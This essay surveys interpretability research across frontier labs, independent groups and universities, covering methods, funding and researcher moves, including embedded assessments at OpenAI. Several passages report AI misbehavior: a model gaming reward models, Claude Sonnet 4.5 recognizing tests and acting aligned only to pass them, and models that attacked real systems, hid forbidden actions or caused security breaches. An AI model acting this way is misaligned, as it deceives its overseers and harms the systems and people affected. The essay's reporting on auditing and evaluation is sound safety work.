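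The experiments are better evidence than the gap between 4 and 5 percent, which means little. Pushing the model's activations toward "this is a test" raised the rate on all six evaluations the team tried, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The team doesn't treat the rate as a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test.

In a final experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Agents with the new tool could find this root cause of the model's odd habits without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the team had used earlier research on the same model to choose which layer to examine. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned the odd habits without connecting them to reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use. The team had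 also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

Chalnev independently developed a method very similar to Anthropic's at about the same time, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Several groups had already trained models to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers they already knew. Anthropic's team removed the need for known answers and had the resources to train the system on one of its largest models.

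### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's other large project of 2026 produced the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

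Here h is the model's running list of numbers at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final, and it is averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary.

The averaging is essential. Suppose strengthening two directions changes the score for "Paris" as follows (the numbers are invented):

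| Direction | Essay on France | List of cities | Recipe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Direction B has the largest effect in the essay, but only A generally makes the model more likely to say "Paris". The J-lens keeps A and discards B.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Only a few of these word directions were strongly active at once. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these directions, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compared the directions to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

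The team also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even without interruptions, and removing the related word directions largely reversed the improvement. This is good causal evidence that the model uses these directions when it isn't talking about them. But in its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

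Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists known for their work on global workspace theory, examined Anthropic's study before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the study changed partly in response to their queries. This is closer to peer review than most lab publications get, although Anthropic's researchers still decided what to change.

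Anyone who can run an open model on 1,000 prompts and calculate the derivatives can make a J-lens, which helps explain why Neuronpedia could offer so many within weeks. A LessWrong post soon proposed a variant called the R-lens, and by October Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had incorporated it into a version that also filters out the noisiest contexts. But showing what the lens reveals in Claude, including versions from different stages of training, required the lab's models.

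### Auditing a model that recognizes the test

In Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0 percent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), this was because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. This figure was far more useful than the zero, though it is rough because the correction was only partial and subtracting a direction may have side effects.

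Such a direction is simple to calculate. For Opus 4.6, the auditors compared the activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a matching prompt that did not, which a graduate student with access to the model could have done.

This case impressed the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda cited it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, as one of the examples that influenced his thinking. On December 1, 2025, the team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that seem important for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on a "proxy task", a test with a clear result that should improve with progress on the real problem. Suppressing test awareness is one example. The team also recommends trying the simplest method first.

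Nanda and colleagues applied this standard to their own past work. They had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with few features, and concluded that they could not say what a smaller reconstruction error meant. They had learned far more from tasks such as the probe tests, where SAEs lost to simpler methods. They did not claim that others should stop trying to reverse-engineer networks.

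One commenter objected that planning research around its likely impact discourages the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The objection is stronger against the whole field than against one team, because DeepMind's choice does little harm as long as someone else pursues the harder goal. OpenAI was pursuing it with weight-sparse models, and Goodfire with parameter decomposition.

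Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks completely. Much of its work now aims to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research.

Lindsey's reasons come from the labs' own systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

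An independent group could work on the same problems with open models, but it would usually learn about such incidents only after a lab disclosed them. The change does leave independent groups with fewer competitors in full reverse engineering than in 2023. But they may also have fewer customers for the results, because both labs have decided that partial explanations are often good enough.

### Facts, games and simple baselines

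Universities led the search for where a model stores facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and two colleagues at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model the start of a sentence about the location of the Space Needle and added noise to the landmark's name until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring blocks of neurons in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had the largest effect.

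They concluded that these blocks look up facts, and tested this by changing one. If a weight matrix W receives the input k for the Space Needle, and v is the output that would lead to a different city, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The added matrix has rank one, like the parts in Goodfire's parameter decomposition. The choice of u determines how much the edit affects other inputs. Suppose the Space Needle's input is (1, 0) and another landmark's is (0.6, 0.8). With u = (1, 0), the second landmark gets 60 percent of the change meant for the first. With u = (1, −0.75), the Space Needle gets the whole change and the other landmark gets none. Meng and colleagues chose u using statistics from many inputs, to change other facts as little as possible.

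The edits worked well enough to start a large line of research, but they were weaker evidence of where a model stores facts than they seemed. In 2023, Peter Hase of the University of North Carolina and colleagues, some of them at Google, found that restoring activations was a poor way to predict which layers were best to edit. Changing a model's answer by altering a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

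In another university project, Kenneth Li and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, tested whether a model that only predicts moves also represents the game. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could not reliably read the board from its activations, but more complex probes could, and changing the represented board changed the moves the model predicted. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later showed that linear probes do work if they are trained to label pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

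The reason is that the model predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black piece is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's. Identifying the piece's color requires combining whose turn it is with whether the piece is "mine" or "theirs", which a weighted sum cannot do. The later researchers found a simpler way to describe the representation that the university team had discovered. Their result also shows that a negative finding can be misleading, since a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

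Universities have also been good at comparing interpretability methods with simpler alternatives. The best-known example is AxBench, the 2025 Stanford benchmark that Neuronpedia hosts. It tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can make a model write about that concept. For the second test, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that keeps mentioning the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

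In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, and the average difference between activations with and without a concept worked best for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either. AxBench was not entirely neutral, because the team also entered its own method, but that method lost to prompting too. Two of the team's leaders, Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora, later worked on Transluce's neuron circuits.

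### Geometry across the boundaries

Research on the shapes that activations form is especially hard to credit to one kind of organization. Simplex found fractals in small transformers, and in October 2025 Anthropic published a study of the geometry behind a counting task. The following month, Ekdeep Singh Lubana of Goodfire and a large group of co-authors, many at universities such as Harvard, published *Priors in Time*.

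They started from the observation that an SAE treats each token separately, although neighboring tokens in a text have a lot in common. Their method, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. In the toy network, suppose a story has been about rain and now mentions a cat as well:

(0.5, 0.87) = (−0.5, 0.87) + (1, 0)

The method separates information that continues from earlier text, such as ongoing rain in a story, from new information, such as a cat. In language models, the predictable part followed slowly changing information, such as the current event in a story, which ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represented poorly. Neuronpedia then put the method on its website. Goodfire supplied the lead author and Harvard much of the team, so it makes little sense to count this as purely independent work.

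Goodfire's comparison of bacteria in Evo 2 belongs to the same line of research. Its partner on that work was Arc Institute, which is neither a frontier lab nor a university.

### The three kinds of organization compared

| | Frontier labs | Independent organizations | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Attribution graphs, natural language autoencoders, the J-lens, weight-sparse models | Path patching, causal scrubbing, an early test of SAEs, skip transcoders, parameter decomposition | Sparse coding, causal abstraction, fact editing; most of the mathematics behind Timaeus |
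| Results on frontier models | Features in Claude and GPT-4; circuits in Claude; test awareness in unreleased models | Almost none from inside closed models; SAEs for DeepSeek's open R1 | Almost none |
| Open releases | Gemma Scope, Circuit Tracer, weight-sparse models | Pythia, SAELens, Neuronpedia, Transluce's neuron descriptions, SAEs for Llama and R1 | NNsight, AxBench |
| Critiques | DeepMind's negative results for SAEs; Anthropic's return to neurons | Feature absorption (joint), differences between SAE training runs, the case for readable neurons | Random networks, SAE probes (joint), simple baselines |
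| Applications | Audits before release, tracing faulty training data | Rakuten's detector, genetic variants, a possible sign of Alzheimer's, fewer hallucinations | Features in protein models |

The independents are weakest in the second row, mainly because only the labs can decide who sees a closed model's activations. In the first row they have done better than their size would suggest, since no lab has published a close equivalent of parameter decomposition. But a new method matters more when others use it, and the labs were ahead on adoption in 2026, when most of the methods Neuronpedia added came from them.

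The independents have probably made the most difference through open releases, since much of the criticism in the fourth row depended on someone else's models, SAEs or code. Goodfire's applications in biology are also distinctive.

Counting publications would not give a fair ranking. Anthropic's list of interpretability publications has 19 entries for 2025. Seven are collections of short updates, and another is the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that several groups tried to replicate. Pythia would count as one paper, although dozens of others depend on it. Citation counts would reflect some of this influence but would also favor older work and public tools over audits that only a lab can carry out.

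Apollo, an independent organization, also played a prominent part in setting the field's agenda. It brought together people from independent organizations, frontier labs and universities for Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems, which appeared in January 2025 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. However, the review's author list is weak evidence of who produced the results it covers.

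Nanda and Arthur Conmy of DeepMind, and Lindsey of Anthropic, co-wrote the review that set that agenda, and all three later helped announce or lead their teams' move toward practical work. So did Bilal Chughtai, the review's second author, who was at Apollo when it appeared and co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* less than a year later. The review judged an explanation by whether it predicted behavior or achieved a practical goal. The labs kept only the second standard and chose the goal based on what their own models were doing.

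## What became of the organizations and their researchers

Chughtai's move from Apollo to Google DeepMind is the kind of case people have in mind when they say that frontier labs absorb the independent organizations. But a lab can absorb an organization in at least four ways, and they differ a good deal in what everyone else loses:

| What the lab does | What happens to the organization | What outsiders lose |
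|---|---|---|
| Buys it | It no longer chooses its own subjects | The lab decides which results and tools to release |
| Hires its people | It carries on with less experience | Whatever those people would have published |
| Becomes its main customer | It keeps its name and staff, but the lab's needs shape the work | Findings that the lab keeps private |
| Takes up its ideas | Nothing changes | Nothing |

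Labs often take up outside ideas, which is what most researchers hope for when they publish. Conjecture's early test of SAEs seems to have influenced Anthropic's choice of method. Independent organizations also take up ideas from labs. EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own version of Anthropic's circuit tracing.

None of the nine independent organizations, from EleutherAI to Transluce, appears to belong to a frontier lab, although OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in 2026. Hiring and paid work are harder to assess than ownership. Two of the earliest organizations gave up interpretability for reasons that did not involve a lab.

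### Conjecture and Redwood change the subject

Conjecture changed its main research direction less than a year after announcing itself. On February 25, 2023, about two months after its report on SAEs, it introduced the new direction, called Cognitive Emulation, according to Conjecture's *Latest Articles*. The goal was to build "predictably boundable systems", meaning AI whose limits developers can know in advance, instead of trying to make a very capable AI share human aims, which Conjecture thought was far harder.

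In March 2026 Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced that the company was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that tries to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

No lab acquired Conjecture, and none seems to have funded it. The EA Forum's reference page *Conjecture* names seven individual investors, including the founders of the payments company Stripe. One investor, Andrej Karpathy, had helped to found OpenAI, but that is a weak connection. When Conjecture lost interest in SAEs, two of the three people who had worked on them there continued at Apollo. The third, Beren Millidge, looked back on the decade in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) and listed helping to start the SAE boom among its achievements.

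Redwood changed direction more often. Its first large project tried to train a model that would never write about someone getting injured, and by its own account it fell well short. It then studied circuits. Its REMIX program temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers to apply its interpretability methods. By 2023 it planned to drop interpretability within six months, and it now works mainly on AI control.

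These changes were hard on the staff. Redwood's research team had shrunk from a peak of 15 people to 10, and about 10 people had been laid off or had chosen to leave, including two of the eight who developed causal scrubbing. Some of them may have gone to labs, but Redwood itself decided to end the program and would have done so even if all of them had stayed.

A small organization can drop a research subject as freely as it can pick an unusual one. A tenured professor can also change subjects, but usually has students in the middle of doctorates on the old one, which slows the change. At Redwood and Conjecture, a few leaders could redirect everyone within months. Such changes of direction have probably set back independent interpretability at least as much as the labs have.

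### Apollo's team moves to Goodfire

The developers of parameter decomposition continued working on it after they left Apollo. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey had all moved to Goodfire by June 2025.

Research on finding a network's real parts has depended far more on a few people than on any of the organizations that employed them. Sharkey has worked on it at three employers in a row. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* lists him as a research engineer at Conjecture, then as a cofounder and chief strategy officer of Apollo, and now as a principal investigator at Goodfire, where his team works on parameter decomposition. Braun also moved from Conjecture to Apollo and then to Goodfire. The method changed from SAEs to parameter decomposition along the way, but the aim stayed the same.

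Apollo lost a cofounder and its most distinctive interpretability project, but its work testing models for deception has grown. Money may have been one reason the team moved to Goodfire, since parameter decomposition needs a lot of computing power and Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025. Goodfire was also devoted entirely to interpretability, which Apollo never was.

The move counts against the simple version of the absorption claim, because the team went from one independent organization to another. However, Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors, which makes it slightly harder to separate independent organizations from frontier labs. So far, Goodfire has still published the team's work in detail, including unfavorable results such as the method's dependence on random starts.

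### Five organizations that carried on

EleutherAI has survived the departure of all three of its founders. Leahy and Sid Black started Conjecture, which drew most of its early staff from EleutherAI. Leo Gao joined OpenAI and became first author of its papers on SAEs for GPT-4 and on weight-sparse models. His move is one of the clearest examples of a lab gaining from an independent group. Yet EleutherAI released Pythia after Leahy and Black had left, and in 2025 it published two of the main critiques of SAEs. Newcomers can take over from people who leave because much of its work happens in public and involves volunteers.

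Decode Research is more vulnerable to departures because it has so few staff. Chanin replaced Curt Tigges, who later became first author on Goodfire's study of neurons. Decode kept releasing software and data through November 2026, so the change did not slow it down for long.

Timaeus continued to publish in 2026, and its leaders helped to start Resolution, which has a broader program. If Resolution does well, Timaeus could get more engineers and computing power to develop its theory. The theory could also become one project among several and lose the leaders' attention, as interpretability did at Redwood. Simplex has the steadiest arrangement of the five because the Astera Institute employs its researchers directly. They don't need to look for grants or customers, but they do depend on Astera's continued interest.

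Transluce still studies neurons, but it now does much other work too. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes Transluce's subjects as AI behaviors in areas such as rogue agents, child safety and manipulation. Transluce investigates incidents and offers Docent, a tool for analyzing what AI agents did. At OpenAI, it will examine the company's alignment tests. The published terms cover transcripts and the models' written reasoning but don't mention activations.

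Apollo and Transluce have therefore both shifted toward testing how models behave. Demand for this testing is understandable after a year in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. But the shift means an organization can grow and gain access to a lab while doing less interpretability than before.

### Tracing fifteen authors

Four early papers are a reasonable sample for checking where researchers went: Conjecture's report on SAEs, Redwood's circuit paper, the first SAE study of public language models, and Apollo's first paper on parameter decomposition. Together they have 15 different authors, with Sharkey on three of the papers and Braun on two.

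Later papers and profiles place at least five of the 15 at a new organization:

| Author | Organization at the time | Later organization |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conmy | Redwood | Google DeepMind |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Redwood and Berkeley | Transluce, while keeping the post at Berkeley |
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture, then Apollo | Goodfire |
| Dan Braun | Conjecture, then Apollo | Goodfire |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo | Goodfire |

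Of the five authors counted, one went to a frontier lab and four went to independent organizations. This shows that not everyone ends up at a lab, but it doesn't show which destination is more common, because ten other authors are missing from the count. If most of them joined labs, the result would be very different.

These four cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq moved within a few months of each other to continue one project, so their three entries are closer to a single decision. There is probably also a bias in the same direction, because researchers at labs may work for years on things the company never publishes, which makes them harder to trace than people at an organization that publishes nearly everything. The table shows a later employer, which may not be the current one. Of the three, only Sharkey's current post at Goodfire is confirmed by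 a profile.

A proper count would take a fixed set of papers, find each author's employer on a current web page, and record the date of each move. It would also need a comparison group of university authors. If half the authors from independent organizations had joined labs after four years, that would be striking only if far fewer university authors had done the same. Similar rates would mean that the labs were hiring from the whole field.

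### Moves in both directions

Outside those four papers, there are well-documented moves in almost every direction:

| Direction | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Independent organization to frontier lab | Gao (EleutherAI to OpenAI), Conmy (Redwood to Google DeepMind), Chughtai (Apollo to Google DeepMind) |
| Frontier lab to independent organization | Cammarata (OpenAI to Goodfire), McGrath (Google DeepMind to Goodfire) |
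| One independent organization to another | Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq (Apollo to Goodfire), Tigges (Decode to Goodfire) |
| University to frontier lab | Kantamneni (MIT to Anthropic), Engels (MIT to Google DeepMind) |
| University to independent organization | Murfet (Melbourne to Timaeus) |

Some of these people had other jobs in between. The list covers only researchers who worked on prominent papers, several of them from Goodfire, so the numbers don't measure how common each kind of move is. The two moves out of labs are still notable because both researchers were senior. Cammarata had helped start interpretability research at OpenAI. Tom McGrath gave up a post leading a research team at Google DeepMind. Goodfire wrote in its February 2026 funding announcement that he left because he believed his life's work meant "going all in on Goodfire", though the company had an interest in describing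 the move that way.

Kantamneni and Engels led the study that found SAE probes no better than simpler methods. Within about a year, both were co-writing papers with teams at frontier labs. Universities therefore lose people to the labs too, and they have no obvious way to match the labs' salaries or access to models.

Six of the 12 researchers in the table went to Goodfire, more than went to all three frontier labs combined. In the same announcement, Goodfire said that members of its team had left startups and nonprofits they had founded and had put academic careers on hold. Interpretability researchers from Apollo and Decode, at least, were as likely to join Goodfire as a lab. This keeps the work outside the labs but concentrates it in one company, whose owners could decide to sell.

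### Grants, investors and customers

How an organization pays its staff affects how easily it can hold on to them. The nine have relied on very different kinds of support:

| Organization | Main support |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Donations, including computing power from companies |
| Redwood Research | Grants of just over $21 million by 2023, about a third of it for a shared office |
| Conjecture | About $10 million from venture investors |
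| Apollo Research | Grants at first, with some commercial contracts |
| Decode Research | Grants, with Anthropic among its supporters |
| Timaeus | Grants, including some from Good Ventures |
| Simplex | The Astera Institute |
| Goodfire | $200 million from investors in two funding rounds, and paying customers |
| Transluce | Donations |

The nonprofits are vulnerable because their donors are closely connected. Open Philanthropy has supported Redwood, Apollo and Neuronpedia, and much of its money comes from Good Ventures, which also funds Timaeus. If these donors lost interest in interpretability, more of the independent organizations would suffer than if a lab bought one of them.

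The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised Redwood $6.6 million but never paid it, because FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also an investor in Conjecture.

Investors have given Goodfire more than nine times as much as Redwood had received by 2023. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million round, which Menlo Ventures led. In Goodfire's announcement of the round, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. B Capital led the next round, of $150 million. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the main investors in that round, but its list was incomplete.

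A minority investor can't normally tell a company what to study. But it can learn of the company's plans early and, depending on the terms, has a say in some of the largest decisions. The interests of several investors matter most when someone offers to buy the whole company.

Private money has not guaranteed survival either. Conjecture, which had investors and planned to sell products, is the only one of the nine organizations to have announced that it is closing.

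### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire about acquiring it in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They discussed a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

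The Information reported in a second article that the talks covered a partnership as well as a purchase, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on neurons. OpenAI was considering paying billions of dollars for a company whose best-known recent work came from a former OpenAI employee. It already had an interpretability team, which had produced the weight-sparse models, so it evidently thought Goodfire could do something this team could not do, or could not do quickly enough.

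No sale followed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives. "More valuable" could mean more useful to the world, worth more money, or both. Goodfire's price had quadrupled within a year, so it might reasonably have expected to be worth more if it waited.

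Independence also has commercial value. Goodfire works with hospitals, technology companies and other AI developers, and says its methods suit any model. OpenAI's competitors would be reluctant to show their models' internals to an OpenAI subsidiary. Anthropic would have been in an especially odd position, because it owned part of Goodfire, which its main rival was about to buy.

This is the closest any of the nine is known to have come to joining a frontier lab. It shows that a lab was willing to consider buying one of them, and that an independent organization with enough money can refuse. Refusing would have been much harder for a nonprofit with six months of funding left.

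### Embedded at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Goodfire became one of four organizations to place researchers inside OpenAI, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. The others were Apollo, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The three organizations with a background in interpretability have quite different jobs:

| Organization | What it examines | Who gets the findings |
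|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports, after possible redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | The public, after possible redactions; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees the full version |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns |

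The last row shows why Mowshowitz thinks this seems "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Goodfire is helping OpenAI's staff improve their models, using the same platform it offers to customers, whereas an assessor normally reports to people outside the company. Goodfire said in 2025 that it planned joint projects with frontier developers, so the arrangement fits its business well.

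Transluce has gone further than Goodfire to show its independence. It accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. It also promises to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. If Goodfire's findings were unfavorable to OpenAI, OpenAI employees would read them first, and outsiders might see only the general lessons.

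The other reading is that Goodfire has obtained access to the internals of a closed model, which independent interpretability researchers have almost never had. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include checkpoints, training data, source code and discussions with the people who built the models. Such resources would be nearly ideal for studying how a bad habit develops during training.

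Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the access as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is more than outside evaluators have usually received. But in September Altman had promised evaluators access like that of employees, and the critics NPR interviewed said the program falls far short of that.

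One critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Casual conversations matter because an outsider often doesn't know which questions to ask. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point and says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

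Restrictions on publication may matter more for research than restrictions on access. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organizations can say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Interpretability results are harder to handle this way because other researchers need the model's activations to check them.

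Goodfire's arrangement is a weak check on OpenAI, because OpenAI is both the subject of the research and its main reader. The research could still be very valuable, especially if Goodfire publishes methods that others can test on open models.

The arrangement also differs from a purchase because Goodfire keeps its other partners, can decline further work, and still employs its researchers. OpenAI's rules for the program include cooling-off periods, which usually delay moves between an assessor and the company it assessed, so hiring may be a little harder too. OpenAI probably gets some of the help it wanted in the summer without owning Goodfire.

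If labs provided most of Goodfire's income, however, they could shape its research almost as effectively as an owner could. For now, Goodfire has biology partners, other customers and $200 million from investors, so it depends less on any one lab than Decode would on a single large donor.
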